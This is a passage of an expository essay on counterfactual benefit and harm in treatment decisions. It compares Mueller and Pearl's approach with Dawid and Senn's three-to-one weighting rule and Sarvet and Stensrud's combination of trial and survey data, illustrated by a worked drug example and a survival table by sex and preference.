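Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a difficult decision because of the 21% risk of harm. They give no rule for making that decision. Dawid and Senn consider a rule of treating only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. Under this rule, a woman should take the drug but a man should not, because his probability of benefit, 0.49, is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63. Under standard decision theory, both should take the drug,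 since it raises each patient's probability of survival by 28 percentage points. If doctors followed the three-to-one rule instead, 28 more men in every hundred would die.

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Their example shows why, but the difference between the rule's advice and the trial result comes from how the rule weighs deaths. The rule advises men against the drug because it counts a death that the drug causes as three times as bad as one that it fails to prevent. Any weight above 0.49/0.21, or about 2.3, would lead to the same advice. If the two kinds of death are equally bad, doctors need only the trial, because the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm always equals the difference in survival that the trial measures.

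Some statisticians have defended unequal weights with the maxim "first, do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud reply that medical ethics can interpret harm differently, as giving a patient a treatment with worse expected results than the alternative, given what the doctor knows. By this definition, giving a man the drug does not harm him, but withholding it would. They say they favour neither approach, but warn that policies based on unequal weights will generally lead to more deaths. Nobody could check directly whether such a policy had achieved its aim, because nobody would know which patients the drug had saved or killed.

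Unequal weights are hard to justify for a man who is choosing for himself and mainly wants to live. He doesn't know whether the drug would save him or kill him, and refusing it reduces his probability of survival from 49% to 21%. A regulator might have a better reason to treat the two kinds of death differently, since people often think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. But withholding the drug for that reason would mean 28 more deaths in every hundred men, which is a lot to accept.

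The survey is more useful for finding out which men should take the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud show how to combine it with the trial to estimate survival separately for people who would choose the drug and people who would avoid it. For example, 21% of all men would survive if nobody took the drug. The men who avoid it and survive are 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. They account for all of these survivors, so none of the men who choose the drug would survive without it. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

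| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

All the women should take the drug, including those who would rather not. The men should do whatever they were already inclined to do, and 70% of them will then survive, compared with 49% if all of them took the drug and 21% if none did. Mueller and Pearl reach the same 70% by imagining that someone finds a marker, such as a gene, for the men whom the drug would kill, but in their example a man's own preference guides the choice just as well.

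Once doctors know what each man would choose, the two approaches no longer disagree. The drug can't kill anyone in the first group, since all of them would die without it, and it can't save anyone in the second. So the recommendation is the same however much weight a doctor gives to harm. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that survey data improve decisions based on expected outcomes exactly when the data raise the lower limit on the probability of harm, as they do here for men but not for women. They argue in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the two approaches agree in uncontroversial settings.

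The table contains only survival rates for groups, so it would be correct whether or not each man has a definite counterfactual answer. Its correctness depends on the trial and the survey covering the same population, and on the drug working equally well in both. Mueller and Pearl admit that medical experts rarely assume this, because taking part in a trial can itself change how patients respond. The relationship between the men's preferences and their response to the drug would also have to stay as it was in the survey. If doctors announced that men who want the drug do well on it, some who would have avoided it might ask for it, and the drug could kill them.
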